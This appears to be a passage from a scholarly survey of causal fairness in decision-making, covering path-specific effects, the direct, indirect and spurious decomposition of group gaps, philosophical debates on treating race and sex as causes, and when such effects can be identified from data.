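Four paths lead from A to Ŷ. Take an applicant with U_Q = 10 and U_T = 5. With A = 0, their schooling is 10, their test result is 15 + 5 = 20, and their score is 20 + 20 = 40. Changing A to 1 along one path at a time gives:

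| Path that carries the change | Schooling, as it enters the score | Test result | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10 | 20 | 40 | |
| A → Ŷ | 10 | 20 | 41 | +1 |
| A → Q → Ŷ | 8 | 20 | 36 | −4 |
| A → T → Ŷ | 10 | 17 | 37 | −3 |
| A → Q → T → Ŷ | 10 | 17 | 37 | −3 |
| All four | 8 | 14 | 31 | −9 |

Computing the effect along the path A → Q → T → Ŷ requires two values of schooling. The equation for the test uses the changed value, 8, so the test result falls by 1.5 × 2 = 3. The equation for the score uses the baseline value, 10, because the direct arrow from schooling to the score is not on the path.

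In a linear model, the effect along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. For this path, the effect is −2 × 1.5 × 1 = −3. The background variables cancel, so each effect is the same for every applicant. Because the model has no interactions, the four effects add up to the total of −9.

### Path effects on groups and on individuals

When a protected attribute has the same effect on everyone, the average effect is also the effect on each person, so it makes no difference whether a fairness standard is about groups or individuals.

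Suppose clerks now calculate the score by hand. Half of them add a point for applicants with A = 1, the other half deduct one, and applicants are assigned to clerks at random. The direct effect of changing A from 0 to 1 is +1 for half the applicants and −1 for the rest. The average direct effect is zero, even though the direct effect is not zero for any applicant. The other three paths still contribute −10, so the total effect is −9 for the first group and −11 for the second.

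An auditor who knew the schooling and test results of applicants with A = 1 could spot the problem, since each of their scores would be one point too high or too low. The scores of applicants with A = 0 would look regular, and the auditor couldn't tell from their records which of them would have gained or lost a point with A = 1.

Path-based fairness standards differ in how they deal with such cases. Some concern averages over a population, including those that Lu Zhang, Yongkai Wu and Xintao Wu proposed in 2017 and Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser proposed in 2018. Loftus and colleagues describe Nabi and Shpitser's approach as first deciding which causal effects should be close to zero, then expressing each of them, where possible, as a constraint on the distribution of the observed data. This avoids specifying structural equations, but the average effect can be zero even in a case like that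 of the clerks.

Nilforoshan and colleagues give a general definition in which the level is adjustable. Let Π be the set of paths judged unfair and W the conditioning set, the observed characteristics within which the condition must hold. Path-specific fairness requires that, for every value a′,

E[D_{Π,A,a′} | W] = E[D | W]

Here D_{Π,A,a′} is the decision a person would get if their attribute changed from its actual value A to a′ only along the paths in Π. If W is empty, the condition applies to the population as a whole. If W contains everything observed about a person and Π contains every path, the condition is counterfactual fairness.

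Even with W empty, this condition is somewhat stricter than requiring a natural direct effect of zero. For a′ = 1, nothing changes for people who already have A = 1, so the condition depends only on the effect among people with A = 0. The start-up would fail the condition because treating the women as men would raise their chance of a job by about 3.5 points on average, even though the effect over all applicants is zero.

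Other standards condition on a person's whole profile from the outset. Silvia Chiappa and Thomas Gillam proposed one in 2018, as a variation on counterfactual fairness. Loftus and colleagues offer their own, which they illustrate by adding a source of funding to the Berkeley example. Sex affects the choice of department M, and both sex and department affect funding F. They count the direct path from sex to the prediction as unfair, along with the path from sex through funding alone. Any path that goes through the choice of department is fair. The standard is:

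P(Ŷ(a′, F(a′, M_a), M_a) = y | M=m, F=f, A=a) = P(Ŷ(a, F(a, M_a), M_a) = y | M=m, F=f, A=a)

On the left, the changed attribute a′ affects the prediction directly and through funding, while the department stays at M_a, the one the applicant chose. A prediction equal to the applicant's funding generally fails, because funding would change with sex even in the same department. A prediction equal to the department passes, although sex influences the choice of department.

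In the linear example, schooling could correspond to the department and the test to funding. The unfair paths would then contribute 1 − 3 = −2 points and the fair paths −4 − 3 = −7, so only two of the nine points that applicants lose would count as unfair.

The clerks also violate this standard, although they satisfy the definition by Nilforoshan and colleagues even if W contains each applicant's attribute, schooling and test result. That definition compares expected values, and a coin toss between one point more and one point less doesn't change the expected score. Loftus and colleagues compare whole distributions. An applicant with A = 0 who was certain to receive a score of 40 would have received 39 or 41 with A = 1, which is a different distribution.

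This advantage disappears for yes-or-no decisions, because the probability of a yes then determines the whole distribution. The college with two admissions readers who have opposite prejudices would pass either standard if it kept no record of who read each application.

### Splitting an observed gap

Path effects can also help to explain a difference in rates that has already turned up in the data. Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim showed in 2018 how to split such a gap into three parts, using what they called the causal explanation formula. In the notation used here, with women as A = 0 and men as A = 1, the gap P(D=1 | A=1) − P(D=1 | A=0) is the sum of:

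- the direct part, P(D(1, M_0)=1 | A=0) − P(D_0=1 | A=0)
- the indirect part, P(D_1=1 | A=0) − P(D(1, M_0)=1 | A=0)
- the spurious part, P(D_1=1 | A=1) − P(D_1=1 | A=0)

One can read this as a walk from the women's rate to the men's. It starts with the women as they are. The direct part changes how the decision-maker sees them, and the indirect part then changes their mediators to what they would have been for men. The spurious part is the remaining distance to the actual men, the same term as in the two-part split of the start-up's gap. It comes from characteristics such as age, which are associated with sex but which sex does not cause. (Plečko and Bareinboim define the indirect and spurious parts with the opposite signs and subtract them, which comes to the same thing.)

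To show why the split matters, they imagine a group of applicants who sue a university over a 14-point gap. The truth is the simplified Berkeley model with committees that ignore sex. But the plaintiffs hire some "(evil) data scientists", who claim to have found that the committees ignore the field and favour men. Men choose science more often in both models (70% against 50%):

| | Committees ignore sex (α = 0, β = 0.7) | Committees ignore field (α = 0.14, β = 0) |
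|---|---|---|
| Women's admission rate, arts and humanities | 10% | 10% |
| Men's admission rate, arts and humanities | 10% | 24% |
| Women's admission rate, science | 80% | 10% |
| Men's admission rate, science | 80% | 24% |
| Overall gap | 14 points | 14 points |
| Direct part | 0 points | 14 points |
| Indirect part | 14 points | 0 points |
| Spurious part | 0 points | 0 points |

A court that sees the rates for each field can tell the models apart at a glance, as long as nothing hidden affects both the choice of field and admission. (Such conditions matter a great deal for what can be estimated from real data.)

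The split between direct and indirect effects depends on which mediators were recorded. If the university kept no record of the field, M would be empty, and the same formula would count all 14 points as direct even though the committees ignore sex. "Direct" only means "not through any of the mediators in the model", so a large direct part is safer to read as a reason to look for missing mediators than as a finding that someone marked applicants down for their sex.

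Plečko and Bareinboim also apply the method to 2018 census data on US government employees, in which men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. They treat age, race and nationality as confounders, and family status, education and work-related characteristics as mediators. Averaging over the two orders of change, they get these estimates, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Part of the pay gap | Estimate |
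|---|---|
| Direct | $9,980 ± $1,049 |
| Indirect | $5,126 ± $778 |
| Spurious | −$1,675 ± $955 |

The three figures add up to about $13,400, which is roughly the reported gap. Taken literally, the paper's sign convention would make the spurious part widen the gap, for a total of nearly $16,800, so the simple sum seems the likelier reading. On that reading, women in the data differ from men in age, race or nationality in ways that slightly narrow the gap. Most of the gap is direct, but the mediators are broad categories, and the direct part includes whatever they miss about people's jobs.

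Plečko and Bareinboim decomposed the racial gap in the predictions of four programs on the COMPAS data. One was an ordinary prediction program, and the other three used well-known methods for achieving demographic parity. All three methods made the gap much smaller but did not remove its direct, indirect and spurious parts. A gap near zero can therefore consist of sizeable parts that offset one another, as the two paths do in the salary example.

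### Whether a spurious difference is unfair

Researchers disagree about whether the spurious part of a gap is relevant to fairness toward the protected group. Suppose a variable X affects both A and the prediction, but A does not affect the prediction. Zhang and Bareinboim would call the resulting difference a type of spurious discrimination. Loftus and colleagues would not call the prediction unfair, because A does not cause it. If it does seem unfair, they say, that must be because X should also count as a protected attribute.

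Kusner and colleagues had taken a similar approach when they proposed counterfactual fairness. They expected the set of protected attributes to include every direct or indirect cause of those attributes in the causal graph. For example, if race is protected and the mother's race is a cause of it, then the mother's race also belongs in the set.

Plečko and Bareinboim object that this requirement is very demanding, because the common causes are often historical processes that nobody has measured. In the COMPAS data, race is associated with both age and sex, and in a standard dataset on adult incomes, sex is associated with age and race. Neither dataset contains variables that would explain these associations. They also mention China's one-child policy, which mainly affected urban areas and shifted the sex ratio there, so where someone lives is associated with their sex.

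Their most troubling case is redlining, in which a lender turns down applications from certain zip codes and so disproportionately rejects members of a minority. If race and location only share a historical cause, no causal path leads from an applicant's race to the decision, and the lender satisfies counterfactual fairness. That seems wrong, especially if the lender picked the zip codes because of who lives there. Loftus and colleagues could add location to the protected attributes, or they could model location as an effect of race, as Kusner and colleagues did with neighbourhood in their crime example. The second option turns the spurious part of the disparity into an indirect effect without changing the data, so some of this dispute is about how to draw the causal graph.

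Another example from Plečko and Bareinboim suggests that the graph alone can't settle the matter either. A company hires accountants on the basis of a test. Women do better on it than men of the same age, which raises their chance of a job by about 15 percentage points. (Plečko and Bareinboim print 14.) But older people also do better, and the women who apply are younger on average, because women tend to leave the profession earlier. This lowers their chance by the same amount, so men and women get jobs at equal rates. The equations are the same whatever the reason women leave, but the cancellation may be acceptable if they prefer to move on to other work, and could reasonably seem unfair if they leave because the profession treats them badly.

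Both sides can agree that the spurious part, which compares different people under the same treatment, exists only between groups. Under the standard fairness model, it vanishes when the people compared have the same confounder values. Leaving it out makes sense if fairness concerns what a person's race or sex does to that person, but not if a group can object to its share of jobs or loans whatever the cause.

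### How analysts decide which paths are fair

Analysts can start from discrimination law. Plečko and Bareinboim connect the direct part to disparate treatment, which concerns whether a similar person outside the protected group would have fared better. They connect the indirect and spurious parts to disparate impact, which covers rules that look neutral but hurt a protected group. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that it serves a business necessity, such as testing a skill the job requires.

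In their audit procedure, the analyst first decides which of the mediators and confounders fall under business necessity. The analyst next tests whether the direct part is zero, since business necessity cannot excuse a direct effect. The analyst then tests the indirect part, unless business necessity covers the mediators, and the spurious part, unless it covers the confounders. In the census example, the hypothetical analyst excuses age, race and nationality but not the mediators, and so finds evidence of both kinds of discrimination.

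The standard fairness model groups all the mediators into a single node, so the effect through them must be accepted or rejected as a whole. In the lecture slides for their framework, Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a jury that accepts pay differences due to education but not those due to gender or age. The mediators in the census data also include marital and family status, and a jury could well accept differences due to education but reject those due to marital or family status. Separating these effects would require a more detailed graph and path-specific effects for each mediator.

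Outside the courts, a common argument is that people are responsible for their own choices. This is the usual reason for treating the path through department choice at Berkeley as fair. Loftus and colleagues call treating it as fair "a judgement call", though one that many analysts would agree with. The argument depends on applicants having chosen freely, and it does not explain why sex and the other causes of the choice interact as they do.

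Nilforoshan and colleagues describe a different argument, based on what a mediator measures. An admissions committee may accept the effect of race that passes through preparation for college, because it wants to assess preparation. It may reject the effect that passes through educational opportunities to the test score without passing through preparation, because that effect may reflect access to coaching or cultural bias in the test. Educational opportunities lie on both the fair path and the unfair one, so the committee can't decide which effects to allow by judging opportunities alone.

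The direct path can be fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that a committee may want to consider race directly, as part of an affirmative action policy, while guarding against the indirect influence of race through biased tests. An audit based on the doctrine of disparate treatment would classify the direct path as unfair, even though the committee wants to keep it.

These judgements can reverse the result of an audit, even when people agree on every equation and all the data. In the linear example, someone who objects only to the direct path will find that the score favours people with A = 1 by one point. Someone who accepts the direct path as affirmative action and objects to all the others will find that the score disadvantages them by ten points.

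## What it means to change someone's race or sex in a model

Every calculation so far has changed A from 0 to 1. Statisticians and philosophers have argued for forty years about what this change represents when A is a real person's race or sex, and some think it doesn't represent anything.

### No causation without manipulation

The statistician Paul Holland held that something can be a cause only if it could, at least in principle, be a treatment in an experiment, a view he summarized as "no causation without manipulation". A drug qualifies, because the patient who took it could have gone without it. Holland thought that race and sex do not, because they are attributes of people rather than things that happen to them. In *Causation and Race* (2003), he therefore denied that race is a causal variable. Holland, who was white, thought it "close to ridiculous" to ask what would have happened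 to him had he been Black.

Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, reconstructs the argument in steps:

1. People have their race necessarily.
2. So a Black person could not have been white.
3. So no claim about what would have happened to her had she been white can be true, except trivially.
4. So the effect D_1(u) − D_0(u) is undefined for her, because one of its two terms does not exist.
5. Every cause has a defined effect on individuals.

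It follows that race is not a cause. The same argument applies to sex, and it also calls average effects into question, since they are averages of individual effects.

Holland suggested that statisticians study race by asking whether a real intervention, such as a change to a test, affects Black and white people differently. This compares the effect of the intervention in the two groups, so it does not require defining an effect of race.

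Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour replied in a 2014 commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes*. Like Pearl, they see no reason to limit causes to things we can intervene on. Marcellesi disputes steps 5 and 1. Holland had said that a child's performance in primary school could not be a treatment in an experiment either, but it plainly affects which secondary schools admit the child, so some real causes fail his test. As for step 1, Holland's only reason for calling race a necessary property was that no experiment could assign it, but whether a person could have been different doesn't depend on whether an experimenter could have made them so.

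Marcellesi also describes an experiment that could assign it. Thirty days after conception, someone gives embryos randomly chosen genes and swaps them between mothers at random, so that chance determines both biology and upbringing. This would be monstrous, and present technology could not do it, but no law of nature seems to forbid it. (It would not assign race if race depends on who one's biological parents are, as Marcellesi admits.)

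Weinberger (2023) argues in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that even if that experiment makes sense, it is the wrong one for most complaints of discrimination. A woman who lost out on a job last week is not asking whether she would have got it if she had lived her whole life as a person of another race, who would probably never have applied. Weinberger thinks the problem with variables like race is often that they can be changed in too many ways, each with its own effect.

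In the simplified Berkeley model with committees that ignore sex, three changes that people might call "the effect of sex" have different results. Writing "male" on a woman's application form would change nothing. Growing up as a man would raise a woman's chance of admission by an average of 14 points. Removing the social pressure that tilts men toward science (λ = 0) would eliminate the admission gap without changing anyone's sex. In this model, do(A=1) means the second change, because changing A also affects the choice of field.

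### The constructivist objection

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the debate about manipulation misses the real problem. As a constructivist about race, she thinks racial categories came from historical practices such as slavery, colonisation and segregation, not from biology. On this view, race is a social status, and skin colour or a name is only a sign of it. The signs are easy to change. In a 1984 comedy sketch, Eddie Murphy put on white make-up to see how New York would treat him as a white man. But she says that anyone who defines discrimination as a reaction to the signs misunderstands what race is.

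She imagines a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who reported that capes affect pedestrians would have missed that people make way for Royals, not for their capes.

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) use this idea to argue against causal graphs. Structural causal models assume modularity, which means that any one equation can be changed without changing the others. Without modularity, an analyst could not change an applicant's sex while keeping the department fixed. They argue that modularity fails when the mediator is part of what the attribute is.

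They use Catholicism as an analogy. Attending Sunday Mass is part of what being Catholic consists in, so a causal arrow between the two would be wrong in either direction. The relation is constitutive rather than causal, just as its being August does not cause it to be summer in the northern hemisphere. A modular graph implies that if all Catholics started going to synagogue on Saturdays instead, Catholicism would otherwise stay the same and keep all its other effects.

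Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the same about the arrow from sex to department choice at Berkeley. In our society, part of what it means to be a woman is that people steer you away from mathematics, so the choice of department is not a separate, later effect of sex. They imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unfair, but it isn't the special wrong of sex discrimination, because earlobes don't affect how people are treated elsewhere in society. If people with attached earlobes were also steered away from mathematics, rejecting them would start to become that kind of wrong. The direct effect of sex is therefore so objectionable because of the same social pattern that the graph assigns to the other paths. They conclude that separating direct from indirect effects has "few normative or metaphysical justifications".

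If they are right, their argument weakens path-specific standards most, since measuring a total effect does not require holding the department fixed. But the earlobe example seems to support a narrower conclusion. The officer's decisions depend on earlobes in both versions of the story, and an experiment could measure by how much. The social background changes how wrong the decisions are.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also concede that altering one feature for one person is easy. A researcher can tell an employer that a candidate is a Catholic who never goes to Mass, and observe how the employer responds. Their objection is about changes at the social level. If men and women applied to mathematics in equal numbers, being a woman would mean something different, and committees might respond to it differently. An equation for D estimated in today's world might then no longer hold.

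### Replies from defenders of causal models

Weinberger replies that a category can be a social construct without being identical to the signs by which people recognise it. An original painting costs far more than a near-perfect forgery purely because of a convention about the value of art. Authenticity is more than a label, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but one can find out how much authenticity adds to the price by labelling an original as a forgery and seeing what buyers offer. In the same way, one can give a commoner a purple cape and see who steps off the pavement. This is a good test of whether pedestrians treat Royals and commoners differently, though it won't explain why Royals have privileges.

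He calls this signal manipulation. The experimenter changes a sign that normally tracks the category, giving it the value it would have if the category were different, but leaves the category itself unchanged. Sometimes interrupting the signal is enough. A 2006 study by Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared racial disparities in traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that police cannot see a driver's race in the dark. A larger disparity by day would be evidence that race affected whom they stopped.

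Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, object that Weinberger would have to count universities, neighbourhoods and social position as mere signals of race, which leaves little of the constructivist view. They keep that view and use two causal models, one high-level and one low-level. Suppose a trainer has taught a bird to peck at anything red. An object's colour causes the pecking, even though nobody can change the object from red to blue while leaving it crimson. This only means that "red" and "crimson" belong in separate graphs. They propose that race is a high-level variable like "red", made up of low-level features such as a person's appearance, ancestry, name and schooling. Changing someone's race means changing enough of these features that the person counts as belonging to another race.

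This works neatly only if the different ways of making the change have the same effect, a condition called causal consistency. The bird meets this condition because it pecks at both crimson and scarlet. Employers may be less consistent, since changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé may have a different effect from changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. The effect of race then depends on how one combines the separate effects, which Mossé and colleagues accept is partly a moral choice.

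Their framework counters the objection that constructivists cannot use causal models, but it doesn't specify which change to make. The US Supreme Court faced that question in 2020, in the case of a man whose employer had fired him for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and concluded that his sex had made the difference. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired, and concluded that it had not. More data about the employer would not settle the disagreement, because both sides agreed on how the employer would have treated each of these people.

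In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) list ten sets of questions they want designers to consider before using a counterfactual. For example, designers should state what they take race to be and why, whom they consulted, which features of a person stay fixed in the imagined world, what they lose by coding race as a variable, and whether their account of race could itself do harm.

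Their criticism of counterfactual fairness is less convincing because they describe it as imagining a person of another race with everything else unchanged. The definition by Kusner and colleagues holds only the background variables fixed and lets schooling and test scores change with race. The critics also ask how anyone knows which features do not depend on race, and that question still applies to this definition.

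Kasirzadeh and Smart also suspect that only a biological view of race would allow such counterfactuals. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race*, an abstract for a philosophy of science conference, argues instead that on many constructionist accounts one can coherently suppose that a person's race is different. Constructionism even weakens Holland's first step, because it treats race as a status that a society assigns, which is less fixed than a person's genes. Mossé and colleagues mention people who passed as members of another race and people whose racial classification changes depending on where they are.

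### Changing what the employer perceives

In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed avoiding the dispute by studying the effect of perceived race instead of race, starting from the moment the decision-maker first perceives it. An experimenter can change a perception. The timing also determines what to hold fixed, which is everything about the applicant up to that moment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view among researchers on causal inference, and observe that people commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment.

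Name-swapping experiments are based on this idea. In the best-known one, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names that sounded Black or white. They chose the names using birth certificates and a survey, and dropped some common Black names, such as Maurice and Jerome, that respondents did not recognise as Black. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks.

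In a much larger experiment, published in 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US employers. A distinctively Black name lowered an applicant's chance of hearing from the employer by 2.1 percentage points. This gap varied widely between companies, and the 20% with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. There was no significant average gap between men and women, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The start-up shows the same pattern across ages rather than companies.

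These experiments measure the path from an applicant's race, through what the employer perceives, to the callback. They leave out the path through schooling and work history, because the experimenters write the résumés themselves. They also leave out people who never apply and everything that happens after the callback. Race could therefore have a large effect on who gets hired even if employers ignored names entirely. As Mossé and colleagues point out, a résumé that is typical for an applicant named Greg may also be unusual for one named Jamal, so the result may not reflect how employers treat the typical Black applicant.

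A name may also change how an employer interprets the rest of the résumé, including the applicant's university and home town. Under Greiner and Rubin's definition, this change is part of the effect because it happens after the employer perceives the applicant's race. Mossé and colleagues argue that the constructivist problem then applies to perceptions of race, since these are as entangled with perceptions of schooling as race is with schooling.

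Marcellesi asks whose perception counts when there are many employers, and why we should replace race with perceived race but not do the same for education or experience. Another difficult case is a white applicant whom an employer rejects in the mistaken belief that he is Black. Perceived race clearly affected the decision, but on the view Weinberger favours, this would not be racial discrimination. Weinberger admits that this conclusion is controversial.

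The most serious limit is that perceived race cannot replace A throughout the graph. Weinberger points out that an employer's perception of an applicant's race today cannot have affected the qualifications she already has. Kusner and colleagues mention perceived race when they defend treating race as a cause, but their own standard, counterfactual fairness, covers every path from the attribute, including those that began years before anyone read an application. Changing perceptions therefore gives the direct effect a clear meaning but does not clarify what counterfactual fairness means.

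### The same person in another world

One problem in this debate is defining what is being changed, and it applies equally to effects on groups and individuals. Both "the average effect of sex on admission" and "the effect of sex on Ruth" are unclear until someone specifies whether the change is to the sex listed on an application form or to the applicant's upbringing.

The other problem is whether Ruth with a different race or sex would still be Ruth. Weinberger thinks this is irrelevant, since causal reasoning needs only that race can vary independently of a person's other properties. Bernstein suggests in *Social Dependence* that gender may be essential to some people, who could not have had another gender and remained themselves, but not to others. If so, an individual-level standard would rely on a counterfactual that is possible for some applicants and impossible for others.

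Bernstein does not think this makes the question meaningless. She compares two claims about a Black woman whom the police pulled over. One is that the police would not have pulled her over if she had not been Black, and the other is that the tulips near Lakeshore Drive would have bloomed sooner if she had not been Black. The first can be true and the second is false, whether or not she could have been of another race. If that is right, step 3 of Holland's argument does not follow from step 2.

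Group-level claims can often avoid the problem of identity. A study can compare a thousand applications marked "male" with a thousand similar ones marked "female" without needing any applicant to appear in both groups. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that causal inference should always work like this, without counterfactuals about single units. Nobody ever sees both D_1 and D_0 for the same unit, so no data can show how the two are related. For example, if nobody records who read each application, even a perfect experiment could not distinguish the college with two prejudiced readers from one where half the applicants would get in whatever their sex and the other half never would.

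Dawid called it "fatalism" to suppose that each unit has a fixed response to every treatment, including those it never receives. He preferred to compare the probabilities of an outcome under each available choice. That is enough for deciding whether to take an aspirin for a headache, but less useful for working out afterwards whether the aspirin cured it. A complaint of discrimination is usually like the second case. Using Dawid's method, a rejected woman could learn how often the committee admits applicants of each sex with files like hers, but not whether it would have admitted her had she been a man.

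His objection also applies to some group averages. Calculating the 31% chance that a rejected woman in arts and humanities would have got in as a man involves treating her actual rejection as evidence about what would have happened to her in another world. A natural direct effect combines one sex with the field the applicant would have chosen as the other sex. Both quantities depend on the same applicant in two worlds, unlike a comparison of admission rates under do(A=1) and do(A=0).

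The constructivist objection, by contrast, is weakest when only one person is changed. Changing one applicant's sex leaves the category as it was, while changing how all women choose their departments might transform it. Mossé and colleagues describe a similar worry that Kohler-Hausmann raises about name-swapping experiments, which is that enough résumés from men called Jamal could change what a city's employers infer from the name. This problem arises when forecasting what would happen if everyone changed at once, but not when averaging the effects of changing one applicant at a time while everyone else stays the same.

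### Reasoning back to different circumstances

In 2024, Lucius Bynum, Joshua Loftus and Julia Stoyanovich proposed an approach that can leave a person's race and sex unchanged. They use backtracking counterfactuals, which keep the model's equations intact, to work out what different background conditions would have led to a different outcome.

The woman in the Berkeley model with U_M = 0.6 and U_D = 0.5 would have got in as a man. With backtracking, we instead ask how she could have got in as a woman. She could have had a slightly stronger inclination toward science (U_M below 0.5) or made a much better impression at interview (U_D below 0.1). A man who made the same impression as she did (U_D = 0.5) needs only a U_M below 0.7. We can therefore say that women need a stronger inclination toward science to get the same result, without supposing that anyone's sex was different.

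The analyst must still decide which alternative circumstances count as close to the actual ones, much as Dwork's rule needs a measure of similarity between people. The equations also treat sex and field as separate variables, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could repeat their objection. And a woman who wants to know whether the university rejected her because of her sex would instead learn what else could have got her in.

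## What data can reveal about groups and about individuals

Even if everyone agrees on what it means to change an applicant's sex, nobody can observe how the change would affect the decision, because each applicant has one sex and gets one decision. A causal quantity is identified if, under stated assumptions, it can be expressed in terms of the distribution of observed data. It is not identified if two models satisfy those assumptions and generate the same distribution but give different values for the quantity, because then no amount of data would be enough to determine which value is right.

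Plečko and Bareinboim prove how far the standard fairness model goes. With enough data, it identifies total, direct and indirect effects for the population, for people with A=a and for people with given confounders. In general it does not identify effects for a single unit or for a profile that includes a mediator or the decision, even if the analyst knows every arrow in the graph. The assumptions accumulate roughly like this:

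| Quantity | What one has to assume |
|---|---|
| Difference between two groups' decision rates | Nothing about causes |
| Total effect, on average or given Z | Nothing hidden confounds the attribute with the mediators or the decision, once we know Z |
| Natural direct and indirect effects | Also, nothing hidden affects both the mediators and the decision |
| Effects along only some of the paths through a mediator | Also, how that mediator would differ for the same person in two worlds |
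| Effects for a full profile or a single unit | Also, something about the form of the equations |

Counterfactual fairness belongs in the last row whenever the profile includes a mediator, such as a test score.

### Formulas for the total and direct effects

The total effect follows from the adjustment formula:

P(D_1=1) − P(D_0=1) = Σ_z [P(D=1 | A=1, Z=z) − P(D=1 | A=0, Z=z)] × P(Z=z)

The average effect is the difference between the two groups within each value of the confounders, averaged using the weights P(Z=z). At the start-up that favours younger men and older women, the differences cancel and the average is zero. The effect among women is calculated the same way, but with the women's age distribution in place of P(Z=z).

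For the natural direct effect, the formula also holds the mediators at their distribution under A=0:

Σ_z Σ_m [P(D=1 | A=1, M=m, Z=z) − P(D=1 | A=0, M=m, Z=z)] × P(M=m | A=0, Z=z) × P(Z=z)

*Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) uses the same expression, which goes back to Pearl's work of 2001. The hard part is the chance of admission for someone the committee sees as a man but who chose a field as a woman, P(D(1, M_0)=1). Among people with the same confounders, the derivation runs as follows:

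1. Split the probability by field. It is the sum, over all fields m, of the chance that M_0 = m and D(1, m) = 1.
2. Write each of these joint chances as the chance that M_0 = m times the chance that D(1, m) = 1.
3. Replace the first factor with the share of women who chose field m, and the second with the admission rate of men in that field.

Step 2 is valid only if D(1, m) and M_0 are independent given Z. This is a cross-world assumption because it relates how a person would be treated as a man to what the same person would choose as a woman. We cannot observe both in any experiment on sex.

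In the Berkeley model where only men in science have an advantage, the observed admission rate is 80% for men in science and 10% for everyone else. Half the women choose science, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 70 = 35 points. This is correct because inclination toward science and interview impressions are independent in that model.

Now suppose they are not. Half of all applicants are well prepared. Women apply to science if they are well prepared and to arts otherwise, while men choose by tossing a coin. Arts admits 70% of everyone. Science admits 40% of well-prepared women, 60% of well-prepared men and 20% of other men. The records would then show science admitting 40% of each sex and arts admitting 70% of each sex, so the formula gives a direct effect of zero. Yet science would admit 60% of its female applicants if it took them for men, and the true natural direct effect is 10 points.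 (Plečko and Bareinboim print a pair of models to make a similar point, with indirect effects of 28% and 4%, but their equations as printed do not generate the same data.)

The adjustment formula correctly gives a total effect of zero in this example, because no hidden variable affects sex. Only the split into direct and indirect effects is wrong. The example is a numerical version of Kruskal's objection to the Berkeley study.

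Signal manipulation helps settle what a change of race or sex means, and it also avoids the cross-world assumption if one can change what the committee sees without changing the applicant. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) shows that a path-specific effect is identifiable exactly when a matching intervention is identifiable in an expanded graph, where the attribute's arrows can carry different values. In the example, an experimenter could mark women's actual applications to science as "male" and see the admission rate rise from 40% to 60%. If the decision-maker is a program, an auditor can do this for every applicant by changing one entry and running the program again.

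### The recanting witness

Even with no hidden variables, data may not be enough to separate the effects along two paths that share a mediator. In the linear example, the effect along the path A → Q → T → Ŷ required two values of schooling for the same person. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable like schooling a "recanting witness" because it responds to one value of the attribute along one path and a different value along another.

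A simplified version of their proof shows the problem. Suppose schooling is either good or poor, everyone with good schooling passes the test and nobody else does, and a college admits anyone who has good schooling or a pass. We want the effect of changing A from 0 to 1 only along the path from schooling through the test. Here are two possible populations:

| Population | Share of people | Schooling with A=0 | Schooling with A=1 | Decision with the change along the chosen path |
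|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 | Poor | Good | Admitted |
| First | 2/3 | Good | Poor | Admitted |
| Second | 1/3 | Good | Good | Admitted |
| Second | 1/3 | Good | Poor | Admitted |
| Second | 1/3 | Poor | Poor | Rejected |

For the last column, the college sees the schooling each person would have with A=0 and the test result they would have with A=1. In both populations, two thirds of people have good schooling with A=0 and one third with A=1. Setting the attribute, the schooling or the test to any values would also give the same results in both. But compared with the two thirds of people the college admits with A=0, the last column shows an effect along the chosen path of 33 points in the first population and zero in the second.

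Avin and colleagues prove that the effect along the chosen paths cannot be identified, even from the results of every possible experiment on the variables, whenever a chosen path and an unchosen path share a mediator and then diverge. If there is no such mediator and no hidden confounding, the effect is identifiable. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the condition as a rule that each arrow leaving the attribute may carry only one value of the attribute.

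In the college example from Nilforoshan and colleagues, the committee accepted the path through preparation but rejected the path from opportunities straight to the test score. Both paths begin with the same arrow from race to opportunities. Under the rule, the committee's distinction therefore cannot be measured from data without further assumptions, even though it may be morally sensible.

One such assumption is linearity, as Avin and colleagues note. If changing the attribute lowers everyone's schooling by 2, one can work out both values of a person's schooling from the one observed. Without linearity, one can still measure the effects along some of the paths. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) describes the general case with four paths, which has the same structure as the linear example. Under standard assumptions, the direct effect (+1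 in the example) and the effect through the test alone (−3) are identifiable. For the two effects through schooling (−4 and −3), only the sum is identifiable.

Two other papers study the effect along a path that runs through one mediator and avoids the witness. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists the assumptions needed when the witness is observed, which again include independence across worlds, and also covers the case where it is hidden. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) gives four ways to identify such an effect despite unmeasured confounding, using proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about the hidden ones. Analysts who use proxies have to defend assumptions about them instead.

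### What a perfect experiment leaves open

The two populations in the table also show why data cannot reveal individual effects. Changing the attribute changes schooling for everyone in the first population but for only a third of people in the second. An experiment that assigned the attribute at random would still show the same rates of good schooling in both populations, because it measures how many people have good schooling under each condition, not what schooling each person would have under both.

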